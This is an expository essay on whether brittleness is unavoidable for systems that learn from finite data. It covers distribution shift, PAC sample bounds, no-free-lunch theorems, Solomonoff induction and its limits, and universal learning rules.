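# Whether brittleness is unavoidable for any system that learns from finite experience

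## What brittleness is and what "unavoidable" could mean

In machine learning, brittleness is a sharp loss of performance after a change in conditions that a competent user would not expect to matter, usually with no signal that anything has gone wrong. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give an example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and does extremely well on photos like those it trained on. By accident, the top-left pixel of every training photo is red. The network then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nothing in the training photos rules out that the network will start labelling cats as dogs and dogs as cats, though nobody seriously expects this of a practical system.

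Let x stand for the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog) and y for the pixel's color (0 for red, 1 for yellow). The designers want the rule x. A rival rule, x XOR y, gives the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. The pixel is red in every training photo, so both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a neural network can represent either about as easily. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with the invented word "grue", which in Aaronson and colleagues' version means green until the start of 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue.

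A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it chooses from, which here includes at least x and x XOR y. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data. Every learner needs one, because logic alone does not require unseen data to have any relationship to the data already seen, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the learner's examples come from (photos with red corners). The deployment distribution is the distribution of situations that the system meets in use (photos with corners of any colour). A distribution shift is any difference between the two, and an input is out of distribution if it was very unlikely or impossible under the training distribution.

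### Brittleness and ordinary error

*Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, borrows the term "brittleness" from the study of materials and applies it to engineered systems in general, where it means a sudden and steep decline in performance once inputs or surroundings go beyond their specified limits. By analogy with metals, the paper treats brittleness as the ratio of hardness to ductility. By this measure, a system that performs very well inside its limits but fails immediately outside them is more brittle than a mediocre one that declines slowly. A classifier that mislabels 5% of photos regardless of their source is inaccurate but not brittle.

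To keep the two apart, it helps to measure how often a system fails, how badly it fails, and whether it signals the failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes all three measures. It borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to assess AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by acting through software tools.

For frequency, Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's success rate under normal conditions with its success rate after a change that leaves the meaning of the task intact, such as reordering the fields in a data file or replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". They divide the second rate by the first and cap the result at 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 45% scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds 45% of the time in both conditions scores 1 because, although it is weak, the change did not make it worse.

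Severity needs its own measure because a system can behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, which an average would hide. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, most of whose failures are benign. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures severity by weighting each breach of a constraint at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its seriousness. It averages only over the tasks in which a breach occurred, so breaching rarely does not improve an agent's score on this measure.

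Whether a system signals its failures depends on how its stated confidence relates to its results. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates successes from failures. A system can have calibration without discrimination. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user still can't tell which answers to check. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) examines a related problem by removing one group of evidence at a time from a model's input. Some high-confidence predictions flipped when a single group was removed, and scores based on these removals identified brittle predictions much more reliably than generic confidence measures did.

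A network that had learned x XOR y would make almost no errors on ordinary photos but would get nearly every photo with a yellow corner wrong. In a family photo album, these errors would do little harm. The network might well give no signal that it was failing and report the same confidence as before, because training never linked a yellow corner with doubt.

Researchers disagree about how sharp such losses usually are. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes performance "cliffs" in systems based on modern machine learning, which are remarkably competent in typical situations but degrade catastrophically with little warning elsewhere. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, disputes both claims. He argues that the performance of deep neural networks falls only gradually as inputs move away from the training distribution, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans. He also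 argues that the networks were never especially reliable within that distribution, since the best image classifiers of the time still failed more than once in a hundred uses. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because average accuracy over many photos can decline gradually while each individual prediction flips from right to wrong at some point, which a user would experience as a sudden failure.

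### The standard guarantee and its condition

Learning theory does offer a guarantee against failure on new cases. Suppose that the hypothesis class H is finite, that one of its rules is exactly right, and that the learner returns some rule with no errors on m independent examples. Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate and δ the probability with which the user will accept being misled by an unlucky sample. Then it is enough to have

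m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of the formula. A rule is bad if its true error rate exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them gets every example right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

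Take a class of 2^20 rules, a little over a million, with ε and δ both at 0.01. The natural logarithm of 2^20 is about 13.86 and that of 100 is about 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.01 is about 1,850 examples. With that many, we can be 99% sure that any rule that fits them all errs on at most 1% of new cases. Doubling the size of the class adds only about 70 examples, whereas halving ε doubles the number needed. If no rule in the class is exactly right, the user may instead want the measured error rate of every rule to be within 0.01 of its true rate. The corresponding bound in Zhao's book is about 96,000 examples.

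A small class of rules keeps performance on new data close to performance on the training data, but it may contain no good rule. Ebtekar and colleagues emphasise that learning theory does not determine which small class to choose. The classical bounds are also of little use for large neural networks, because these networks often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit arbitrary labels.

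For brittleness, though, the decisive condition is that the "new cases" must come from the same distribution as the training examples. The proof works because every training example has a chance of exposing a bad rule, which is true only if the situations in which the rule errs turn up in training. The formula therefore doesn't bound the error rate under any other distribution. If the class contains both x and x XOR y, and all the training photos are red-cornered, the guarantee holds for both rules, and both have an error rate of zero on further red-cornered photos. On yellow-cornered photos, their error rates are zero and 100%, however many red-cornered photos are added to the training set.

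### Kinds of distribution shift

Deployment can differ from training in several ways, and they do not all threaten a learner equally.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers stays the same. The yellow pixel is an example, since a cat with a yellow corner is still a cat. A new hospital scanner is another, provided the same tissue still means the same diagnosis. Brittleness in the strict sense arises mostly under covariate shift, because the user sees the same task and has good reason to expect the same performance.

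A shift in the mix of groups is different, because every case may be of a familiar kind. Suppose that a system errs on 1% of cases from a group that makes up 95% of its training data, and on 20% of cases from the group that makes up the other 5%. Its overall error rate is just under 2%. If the two groups are equally common in use, the rate rises to 10.5%, although the system treats each case as it did before. Its weakness on the smaller group was already present but was hidden in the average. Label shift is closely related, but there the answers themselves become more or less common. For example, a disease may become rarer but look the same in each patient who has it.

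In concept shift, the rule that links inputs to correct answers changes. A language model that learned the law before a reform will give answers that used to be right. More care with the old data could not have prevented this, since those data were correct. It is also doubtful that such a failure counts as brittleness, because a competent user who knows of the reform would expect it to matter. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds adversarial shift, in which someone chooses inputs to make the system err.

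Zhao warns that the most common mistake with these names is to apply one without checking that the part it assumes is stable really is stable. If the new scanner arrives together with new diagnostic criteria, an engineer who prepares only for unfamiliar images will miss the change in how images should be labeled. Theorems about learning under shift all assume something about what deployment still shares with training.

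### Three claims about what is unavoidable

"Brittleness is unavoidable" can be a claim about logic, about the world as it is, or about engineering practice, and different evidence would settle each one.

The logical version is that every learner fails in some possible world, where a world is an assignment of right answers to inputs. Suppose that in one world someone has deliberately swapped the labels of all photos with a yellow corner. There, x XOR y is the correct rule and x fails on every yellow-cornered photo. In the ordinary world, x is correct and x XOR y fails on those photos. Both worlds produce the same red-cornered training photos, so no learner can succeed in both. Proofs that no learner succeeds in every world extend this reasoning to all problems, but they do not show that the real world is one with swapped labels.

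The stronger claim is that every learner fails somewhere in the actual world. It depends on facts about actual inputs and answers, but it can be true and still matter very little. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) show how in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They define a language model very broadly, as any computable mapping from text to text, and a hallucination as an output outside the set of acceptable answers. Strengthening an earlier result, they prove that there is an assignment of acceptable answers under which every language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. Strictly, this concerns a possible world, though other writers have cited the earlier result as a reason people must learn to live with hallucinations in the actual world.

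In the same setting, Suzuki and colleagues also prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given enough good training data and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs will be. The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose a system fails on every text longer than a million characters. There are infinitely many such texts, but if only one request in a billion contains one, these failures are just as rare. However, the proof does not cover the case where training and deployment distributions differ, which is where brittleness arises. Both theorems also concern wrong answers in general, and a wrong answer to a question that no user would expect the system to handle is an error but not brittleness.

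The practical claim is that learners will keep failing often enough to matter. How often that is depends on the stakes. According to Lohn's summary, aviation standards range from one failure per thousand hours for low-risk systems to one per billion hours for the most critical. A classifier that handles ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the thousand-hour standard. At the corresponding error rate, with the same million rules as before, the number of examples that the finite-class formula gives as sufficient rises from 1,850 to roughly 600 million, even without distribution shift. Safety standards can accept a less reliable component if it signals high uncertainty in time for a human to take over.

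People who call brittleness unavoidable often mean the practical claim and support it with an argument about how systems work. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, for instance, argues that the brittleness of narrow systems is structural, because they depend on humans to retrain them when conditions change. If this is right, it applies to systems that stop learning at deployment, but it doesn't settle whether a system that kept learning would also be brittle.

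The pixel example proves the logical claim but doesn't show how often real classifiers fail because of one pixel. A long record of failures in existing systems supports the practical claim about those systems without showing that a better learner would share them. Each argument for or against unavoidable brittleness therefore needs to be tested separately against each of the three claims.

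## No-free-lunch theorems and what they leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems concern what a learner can conclude from data alone. Wolpert and Schaffer published the first of them in the early 1990s. The theorems extend the swapped-labels argument to learning problems in general, showing that whatever a learner does with its data, it will fail on some problems.

### The proof by counting

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and a learner has seen the right answers for m of the inputs. Any function that agrees with those m answers could be the true one. Each of the n − m unseen inputs can have any of the k answers, so k^(n−m) functions remain. For any one unseen input, each possible answer comes from exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions, because the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs are still free. This number is the same for every answer, so the data give no reason to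 prefer one.

Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example in which inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, so 0 follows 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these three points. The same number of them, about 15 quintillion (19^15), give each possible value of f(0).

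Most people would guess that f(x) = x and predict 0. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (mod 19)

fits equally well, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. It predicts that f(0) = 9. Since 19 is prime, the product is zero nowhere else, and the two rules disagree on all 16 unseen inputs.

Class size alone doesn't justify preferring the straight line to the cubic. The standard guarantee needs fewer examples for a smaller hypothesis class, and there are only 361 rules of the form ax + b, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. However, the cubic belongs to an equally small class, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. This second class looks rigged, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the situation is symmetric without our intuitive preference for the straight line. Each class does well if its own rule is true and badly if the other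 is. A general preference for low-degree polynomials wouldn't settle the matter either, since it does very badly on the equally simple rule "round x down to the nearest ten".

A learner still needs a bias even if it tests its rules on held-out data. Suppose it picks a rule at random from those that fit the training data, tests it on some held-out inputs, and repeats this until a rule passes. That rule is right on the training and held-out inputs, but no better than chance on all others.

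### Wolpert's theorem and the textbook version

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the original results with an example in which someone predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over the 8 histories, the error rate is therefore 1/2 for every method, including the one that always predicts "tasty".

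Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a much more general result of this kind about off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs that did not occur in training. For loss functions that count errors, every learning algorithm has the same off-training-set error when averaged over all target functions. One of his examples is cross-validation, a standard method that tests several algorithms on data held back from training and chooses the one with the fewest errors. Averaged this way, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one with the most errors.

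Wolpert also showed that a low training error, a small hypothesis class and a large training set do not together make a low off-training-set error likely. This seems to contradict the standard guarantee. The two results differ partly because the guarantee also counts errors on inputs seen in training, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that including those inputs often hardly changes the error rate. With 40 yes/no features, uniformly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, the two error rates differ on average by less than about one in a million.

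They explain that if all target functions are equally likely, a class of moderate size almost certainly contains no useful rule. For the class of 2^20 rules from the earlier calculation and 1,850 different inputs with random yes/no labels, the probability that any rule fits all the labels is at most 2^20/2^1850, or 2^−1830. The guarantee still holds because a rule with no training errors almost never turns up. Wolpert's statement is about what follows when one does, and with random labels such a rule fits the training data only by luck.

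A version of the theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook counts errors on every input and doesn't assume that all target functions are equally likely. For any learner that gets at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is a problem on which its error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though another learner solves that problem perfectly. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) states the theorem in a general form that yields these figures.

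The proof uses the same counting. Take a yes/no problem with 2n equally likely inputs and n training examples. At least half of the inputs remain unseen, and on each of these the learner is wrong under half of all labelings. Its error rate averaged over all labelings is at least 1/4, so under at least one labeling its expected error rate is at least 1/4. For that labeling, let p be the probability that the training sample leads to an error rate of at least 1/8. The error rate is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the others, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

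The condition on the number of examples is easy to meet. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, so any realistic training set covers far less than half of them.

### Learning how to learn

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof still applies when a learner takes its bias from experience, for example by preferring smooth or simple rules because that preference worked on a thousand earlier problems. Suppose there are N problems, and the solution to each is a function from n inputs to k answers. There are k^n such functions, so predicting which function solves each problem is itself a learning problem, with N inputs and k^n possible answers. Even after the learner has seen the complete solutions to the first m problems, the remaining possibilities are split evenly over all k^n solutions to the next.

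In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, natural selection does not prepare a population for new situations if every possible behavior was equally common at the start. The model examines whether evolution is a counterexample to the no-free-lunch theorems, since it started from almost nothing and produced animals that learn well. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Every day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors get those three right, but if a new number comes up on the fourth day, only one in 19 of them survives, the same fraction as on the first day.

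Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution started with a bias toward some functions. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which would have made functions such as f(x) = x more common than others. Selection can build on such a bias but cannot create one from a uniform start. Similarly, an engineer who trusts a network design because it worked on a hundred tasks is assuming that the next task resembles them, which may be very reasonable but does not follow logically from the hundred successes.

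### Whether real problems resemble random ones

The most common criticism of Wolpert's theorem is that it averages uniformly over all target functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating these functions as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the odds for a new case stay fifty-fifty however many examples one has seen. Under that assumption, all algorithms perform equally well on average.

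In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) replies that he uses the uniform average as an analytical tool and doesn't claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. He adds that calling the real distribution non-uniform gives no reason to prefer any algorithm, because all algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average needs a justification just as much as the first. Wolpert is still right that a critic has to say how real problems are non-uniform.

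Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) say in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. At most one in 2^99 strings of any given length has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string itself, so a uniform average over all problems is almost entirely an average over patternless ones.

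To test whether real labels are like this, Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress them. Random labels can almost never be compressed much. The higher the probability a network gives the right labels, the shorter their code can be. The total length must also include the compressed network and the decompression program, since otherwise the network could just store the labels. Even so, the total was well below the length of the uncompressed labels for most of the datasets they tried, which included tables of data as well as photographs.

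They then asked whether neural networks share the preference for simplicity. In one experiment, they turned rows of data tables, on subjects such as flight delays and ad clicks, into images with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighboring pixels are related, but the tables had no such structure. The networks still performed well on test data, and a bound based on how much each trained network could be compressed accounted for most of that performance.

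Two further experiments used language models. In the first, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and larger versions gave simple sequences higher probability than smaller ones did. In the second, untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple repeating patterns far more often than chance would, and training strengthened this tendency.

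These results are good evidence that the uniform average is a poor guide to the problems people actually give to neural networks. They do not refute the theorems, because the step from past datasets to future ones is itself an induction. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any preference among rules counts as a preference for simplicity in some description language, and proposals such as Solomonoff induction, which favors short programs, depend on the choice of language. Simplicity also does not always distinguish a good rule from a brittle one. In the example of the colored pixel, x and x XOR y both have very short programs.

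### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a procedure which takes only data as input must have a bias. They deny that this leaves standard algorithms without justification, because many of these take a second input, a model, which is where the user states the bias. One such algorithm is empirical risk minimization, which receives data and a hypothesis class and returns the rule in the class with the fewest training errors. For a class F and n independent examples from one distribution, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

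√(ln|F| / (2n)).

With 2^20 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. By the same argument, an algorithm that returned the rule with the most training errors would come within 2.6 points of the worst rule in the class. A user with reason to think the class contains a good rule therefore has reason to prefer the first algorithm, regardless of the average over all possible problems.

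The argument justifies the algorithm given a model, but the choice of model still needs justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the user's reasons for choosing the model rest on earlier inductions, which need justifying in turn. They also acknowledge that deep learning fits their account badly, because a large network can represent almost any continuous function, so the hypothesis class expresses hardly any bias. In their view, much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit. Goldblum and colleagues attribute most of it to the network's architecture instead. Either way, the user has not written down the assumption on which the system's success depends, and so can't easily check whether it still holds in a new setting.

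### When inputs are concentrated

The textbook theorem gets its hard problem by making all inputs equally likely, whereas in practice some inputs are far more common than others. Suzuki and Wang measure this with Rényi entropy, a family of quantities that are largest when a distribution is uniform. The exponential of the entropy can be read as an effective number of inputs. One member of the family gives

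effective number = (sum of √q over all inputs)²,

where q is the probability of each input. For N equally likely inputs, this is N. Now suppose that 1,000 common inputs share 99% of all uses equally and that a million rare ones share the remaining 1%. The effective number is then only about 17,000.

Suzuki and Wang prove that the amount of data sufficient to keep a learner's true error rate close to its training error rate grows roughly in proportion to the effective number, regardless of the model's size. The proof covers deterministic learners that ignore the order of their examples. They also prove a matching no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that n examples can be too few if all one knows is that the effective number is at most 2n. Nobody can use these results to check a real system, because reliably estimating the entropy takes at least as much data as successful learning does.

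The improvement occurs because, when inputs are concentrated, most new cases repeat ones the learner has already seen. The theorem assumes nothing that would help with the rest. In the example, a learner could get every one of the million rare inputs wrong and still have an error rate of only 1%, but that rate would rise if the rare inputs became more common.

### Needing a bias and being brittle

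The theorems prove the logical claim that every learner fails in some possible world. Applying them to the actual world requires a further premise about which problems occur in it. One sufficient premise is that two real tasks share all their training data but later have different right answers. For example, two hospitals might label ordinary scans the same way but follow different rules for a rare finding. A learner given only the shared data could not succeed in both hospitals, though it might if it also knew which hospital each scan came from. The theorems do not show how common such pairs of tasks are. They give even less support to the practical claim, which depends on how often systems fail in use.

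The failures in these theorems also look different from brittleness. If all functions are equally likely, a learner does no better than chance on any unseen input, and its user would find out at the first test. With 19 possible answers, a random rule gets ten held-out inputs right about once in six trillion attempts. A brittle system passes such a test and fails later, after a change that seemed harmless. The textbook theorem involves no such change, because it assumes the same distribution in training and deployment. Goldblum and colleagues likewise distinguish between problems that a learner cannot learn and out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails.

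A learner can depend completely on its bias without being brittle. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and a learner considers only rules of the form ax + b. Any two distinct examples are enough for it to find the right rule, after which it makes no errors on any input. The same bias would lead to large errors if the true function were the cubic.

The counting proof does show that if the network that classifies cats and dogs handles yellow corners correctly, that robustness must come from its inductive bias or from data other than red-cornered photos.

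## Universal learners and their limits

If every learner needs a bias, one response is to look for a bias broad enough to cover every real problem. A universal learner is designed to succeed on every problem in some very wide class, such as all sequences that a computer program can produce. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that a single universal bias lets an algorithm succeed in all the problem domains that interest us. If so, brittleness would result from learners being too narrow and would fade as they became more general. The best-known candidate for a universal learner is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin later made rigorous.

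### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one bit at a time. It starts with every program that could be producing the sequence and gives each a weight of 2^(−length), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1024 and an 11-bit program gets half of that. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. To predict the next bit, the learner averages the programs' predictions in proportion to their weights. When the actual bit arrives, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit, which eliminates any program that gave it a probability of 0, and then rescales the remaining weights.

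The usual measure of performance here is log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the learner assigned to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1024 gives a loss of 10 bits. The total loss on a sequence is −log₂ of the probability the learner assigned to the whole sequence. Regret is the learner's loss minus a competitor's loss.

The mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum over all programs, each contributing its weight w times its own probability for the sequence. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so against any program in the mixture

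regret ≤ log₂(1/w).

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, stresses that this bound holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from.

Suppose a K-bit program prints the sequence. Its weight is 2^(−K) and its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most K bits in total. Each time the learner predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit. It therefore makes at most K errors. If the program is 500 bits long, the learner makes at most 500 errors, even over a billion steps.

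This assumes that some program produces the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims that computable processes include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg finds that assumption hard to evaluate and examines a more modest one, that the prediction methods people can develop are computable even if nature is not. The regret bound then guarantees that the mixture does nearly as well as any of those methods, though it may still do badly if they all fail.

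### What a rival already knew

The regret bound is weak when the competing predictor has a long program. A predictor that contains a large library might take billions of bits to write down, and a bound that allows billions of bits of regret is too loose to be useful.

Ebtekar and colleagues fix this by giving the learner access to background data, which one can picture as a computer holding a snapshot of the web. A short program can then fetch and run anything stored there. They prove that, for any rival and any data,

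regret ≤ (the rival's information about the data) + constant.

The rival's information about the data is the number of bits by which the learner's loss on the data would fall if it were also given the rival's code. A rival containing a billion random digits unrelated to the data has almost none. A rival that stores the results of the 1,000 coin flips used as a test has about 1,000 bits, and could beat the learner by that much.

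A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. On average, a program of r bits, even one that uses random numbers, produces a rival with at most about r bits of information about the data beyond what the background data contains. An engineer who has only the background data therefore can't expect to write a much better predictor.

The theorems offer a way to determine whether brittleness comes from a bad algorithm or from missing information. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If Solomonoff induction made the same mistakes given the same data, a better general-purpose algorithm would not help, and engineers would have to supply more data or assumptions. If it avoided them, a better algorithm might be possible.

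Whether the learner passes the test depends on which rule is shorter. In the colored-pixel example, suppose the program for x XOR y is 5 bits longer than the program for x. If these are the only two rules considered, the odds start at 32 to 1 in favor of x. Both rules predict every red-cornered photo correctly, so the odds are still 32 to 1 after ten million such photos. The learner therefore gives the right label for the first yellow-cornered photo a 97% probability. But the same arithmetic applies when the unwanted rule is shorter. If "water in the background" takes 5 bits fewer to express than a description of the birds themselves, the learner will be 97% confident in the wrong label for a water bird photographed on land.

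### When the rule changes late

The cap on errors does not determine when they occur. Suppose a sequence has followed one rule for a million steps, the learner has long since stopped making errors, and then the rule reverses. A program that prints the whole sequence, including the change, is about 20 bits longer than the program for the old rule, because specifying one step out of a million takes about 20 bits (2^20 is 1,048,576).

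Until the change, these two programs make identical predictions, so their weights keep their initial ratio of about a million to one. If we consider only these two, the learner gives the actual first bit after the change a probability of about one in a million. This confident error adds 20 bits of loss in a single step. The same bit rules out the old program, so the learner follows the new rule from the next step on.

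The 20 bits also allow a longer run of errors. If naming the step took 8 bits and describing the new rule took 12, the learner might make one error with 99.6% confidence and then up to 12 more while it worked out the new rule. Either way, the errors come just after conditions change, when a user who had watched a million correct predictions would be least prepared for them.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that after a run of zeros, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a 1 tends to zero as the run gets longer, so a longer record of success makes the first error more confident. They also describe a version that treats past experience as background data and restarts its weights at the beginning of each episode. In this version, the probability of a 1 at the start of an episode never falls below a fixed positive level, however many zeros came before. However, the regret bound applies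 to each episode separately, so over 1,000 episodes the bound on total regret is 1,000 times as large.

A universal learner can fail sharply and without warning, but it recovers quickly because it receives the right answer after every prediction. Without those answers, the cap would no longer hold. A system that stopped learning at deployment could repeat the same error on every later case.

The cap also counts all errors equally, regardless of the harm they do. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. Many real decisions do not allow hedging. If the learner must commit to 0 or 1 and an opponent always supplies the other bit, the learner errs at every step. Over 1,000 steps, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least 500 times, so the learner makes at least 500 more errors than the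 better of these two rules. This does not contradict the K-error bound, because no program can produce the sequence that makes Solomonoff induction err at every step.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. Hilary Putnam used this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In Sterkenburg's short version, the program runs the predictor on the sequence so far, outputs a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2, and repeats. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Solomonoff induction does learn them all, so no computer can run it.

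Extending the predictor to handle the sequence it gets wrong does not help, because the extended predictor gets another sequence wrong. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that such a sequence is about as simple as the predictor, since the program that generates it is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse each output.

Any predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long, so no short algorithm can be a very powerful general learner, even with unlimited data and computing time. Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough for such a predictor. A simple predictor can still succeed on some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 is eventually right about any sequence that becomes all zeros, however complicated its beginning.

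Putnam's argument shows that any computable learner fails in some world with a fairly short description, which strengthens the logical claim that every learner fails in some possible world. The failure starts at the first step, so a user would notice it at once. It would look like brittleness if the sequence instead followed a simple rule for a million steps and then began to reverse the learner's predictions. The program that generates this sequence is longer only by the rule and the number of the step where the reversals begin. But the right answers in such a world depend on the learner's own predictions, and the argument gives no reason to think that photos of cats and dogs behave like this. The closest real counterpart is a person who studies a system to defeat it.

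Approximations of Solomonoff induction exist, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite experiments that trained neural networks on the output of random programs run with a time limit. The networks also did well on unseen inputs. By the counting theorem, the synthetic data alone can't explain that success, so the networks must have had a suitable bias before training. Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence is preliminary that modern AI systems resemble universal induction.

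### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it uses. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translator, so the choice of language changes the cap on errors by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language.

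However, the constant can exceed the number of steps in any practical run. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a language that has no programs of m bits or fewer. The K-error bound then allows an error at each of the first m steps, and m could be a billion. More generally, the choice of language can give a universal learner almost any set of initial expectations about sequences of a given length, so it reintroduces the bias that universality seemed to make unnecessary.

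*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that the two standard defenses are incompatible. Proponents answer the worry that the choice of language is arbitrary by pointing to convergence in the long run, and the worry that the method is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But no computable approximation has the same long-run behavior, so proponents can't rely on both answers. Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the first worry by adding the languages people use to the background data, where a short program can reach any of them. This makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't solve the approximation problem.

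A bad choice of initial weights does more lasting damage when the learner also acts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose actions for reward. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy and give a large initial weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives another reward once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, so it never learns that deviating is safe. In one example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and AIXI sticks to a policy that gets every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them right.

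*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that added exploration can reduce the problem. However, Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent with a long-run guarantee has to try actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

Other researchers seek a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's cap and obtain learning rules that computers could run. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) allows any fixed, noise-free function from inputs to correct answers. The inputs can come from any random process, including one whose distribution keeps shifting. A learning rule is universally consistent under a process if its average loss tends to zero whatever the function is. Some processes make this impossible, so Hanneke looks for a single rule that achieves it under every process where it is possible.

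Hanneke proves that no such rule exists for a learner that becomes fixed when training ends. He constructs one for a learner that keeps updating on the new inputs it meets, even without their right answers. Both kinds of learner can succeed under exactly the same processes, but only the adapting learner can use one rule for all of them. This is a theoretical reason to expect more brittleness from systems that stop adapting at deployment.

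Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, solves the case in which the learner also sees the right answer after each prediction. Ordinary nearest-neighbor prediction, which copies the answer of the most similar past example, can fail because a few misleading examples may serve as the nearest neighbor repeatedly. Blanchard's rule deletes an example once it has served as the nearest neighbor twice, which lets the rule learn under every process for which learning is possible.

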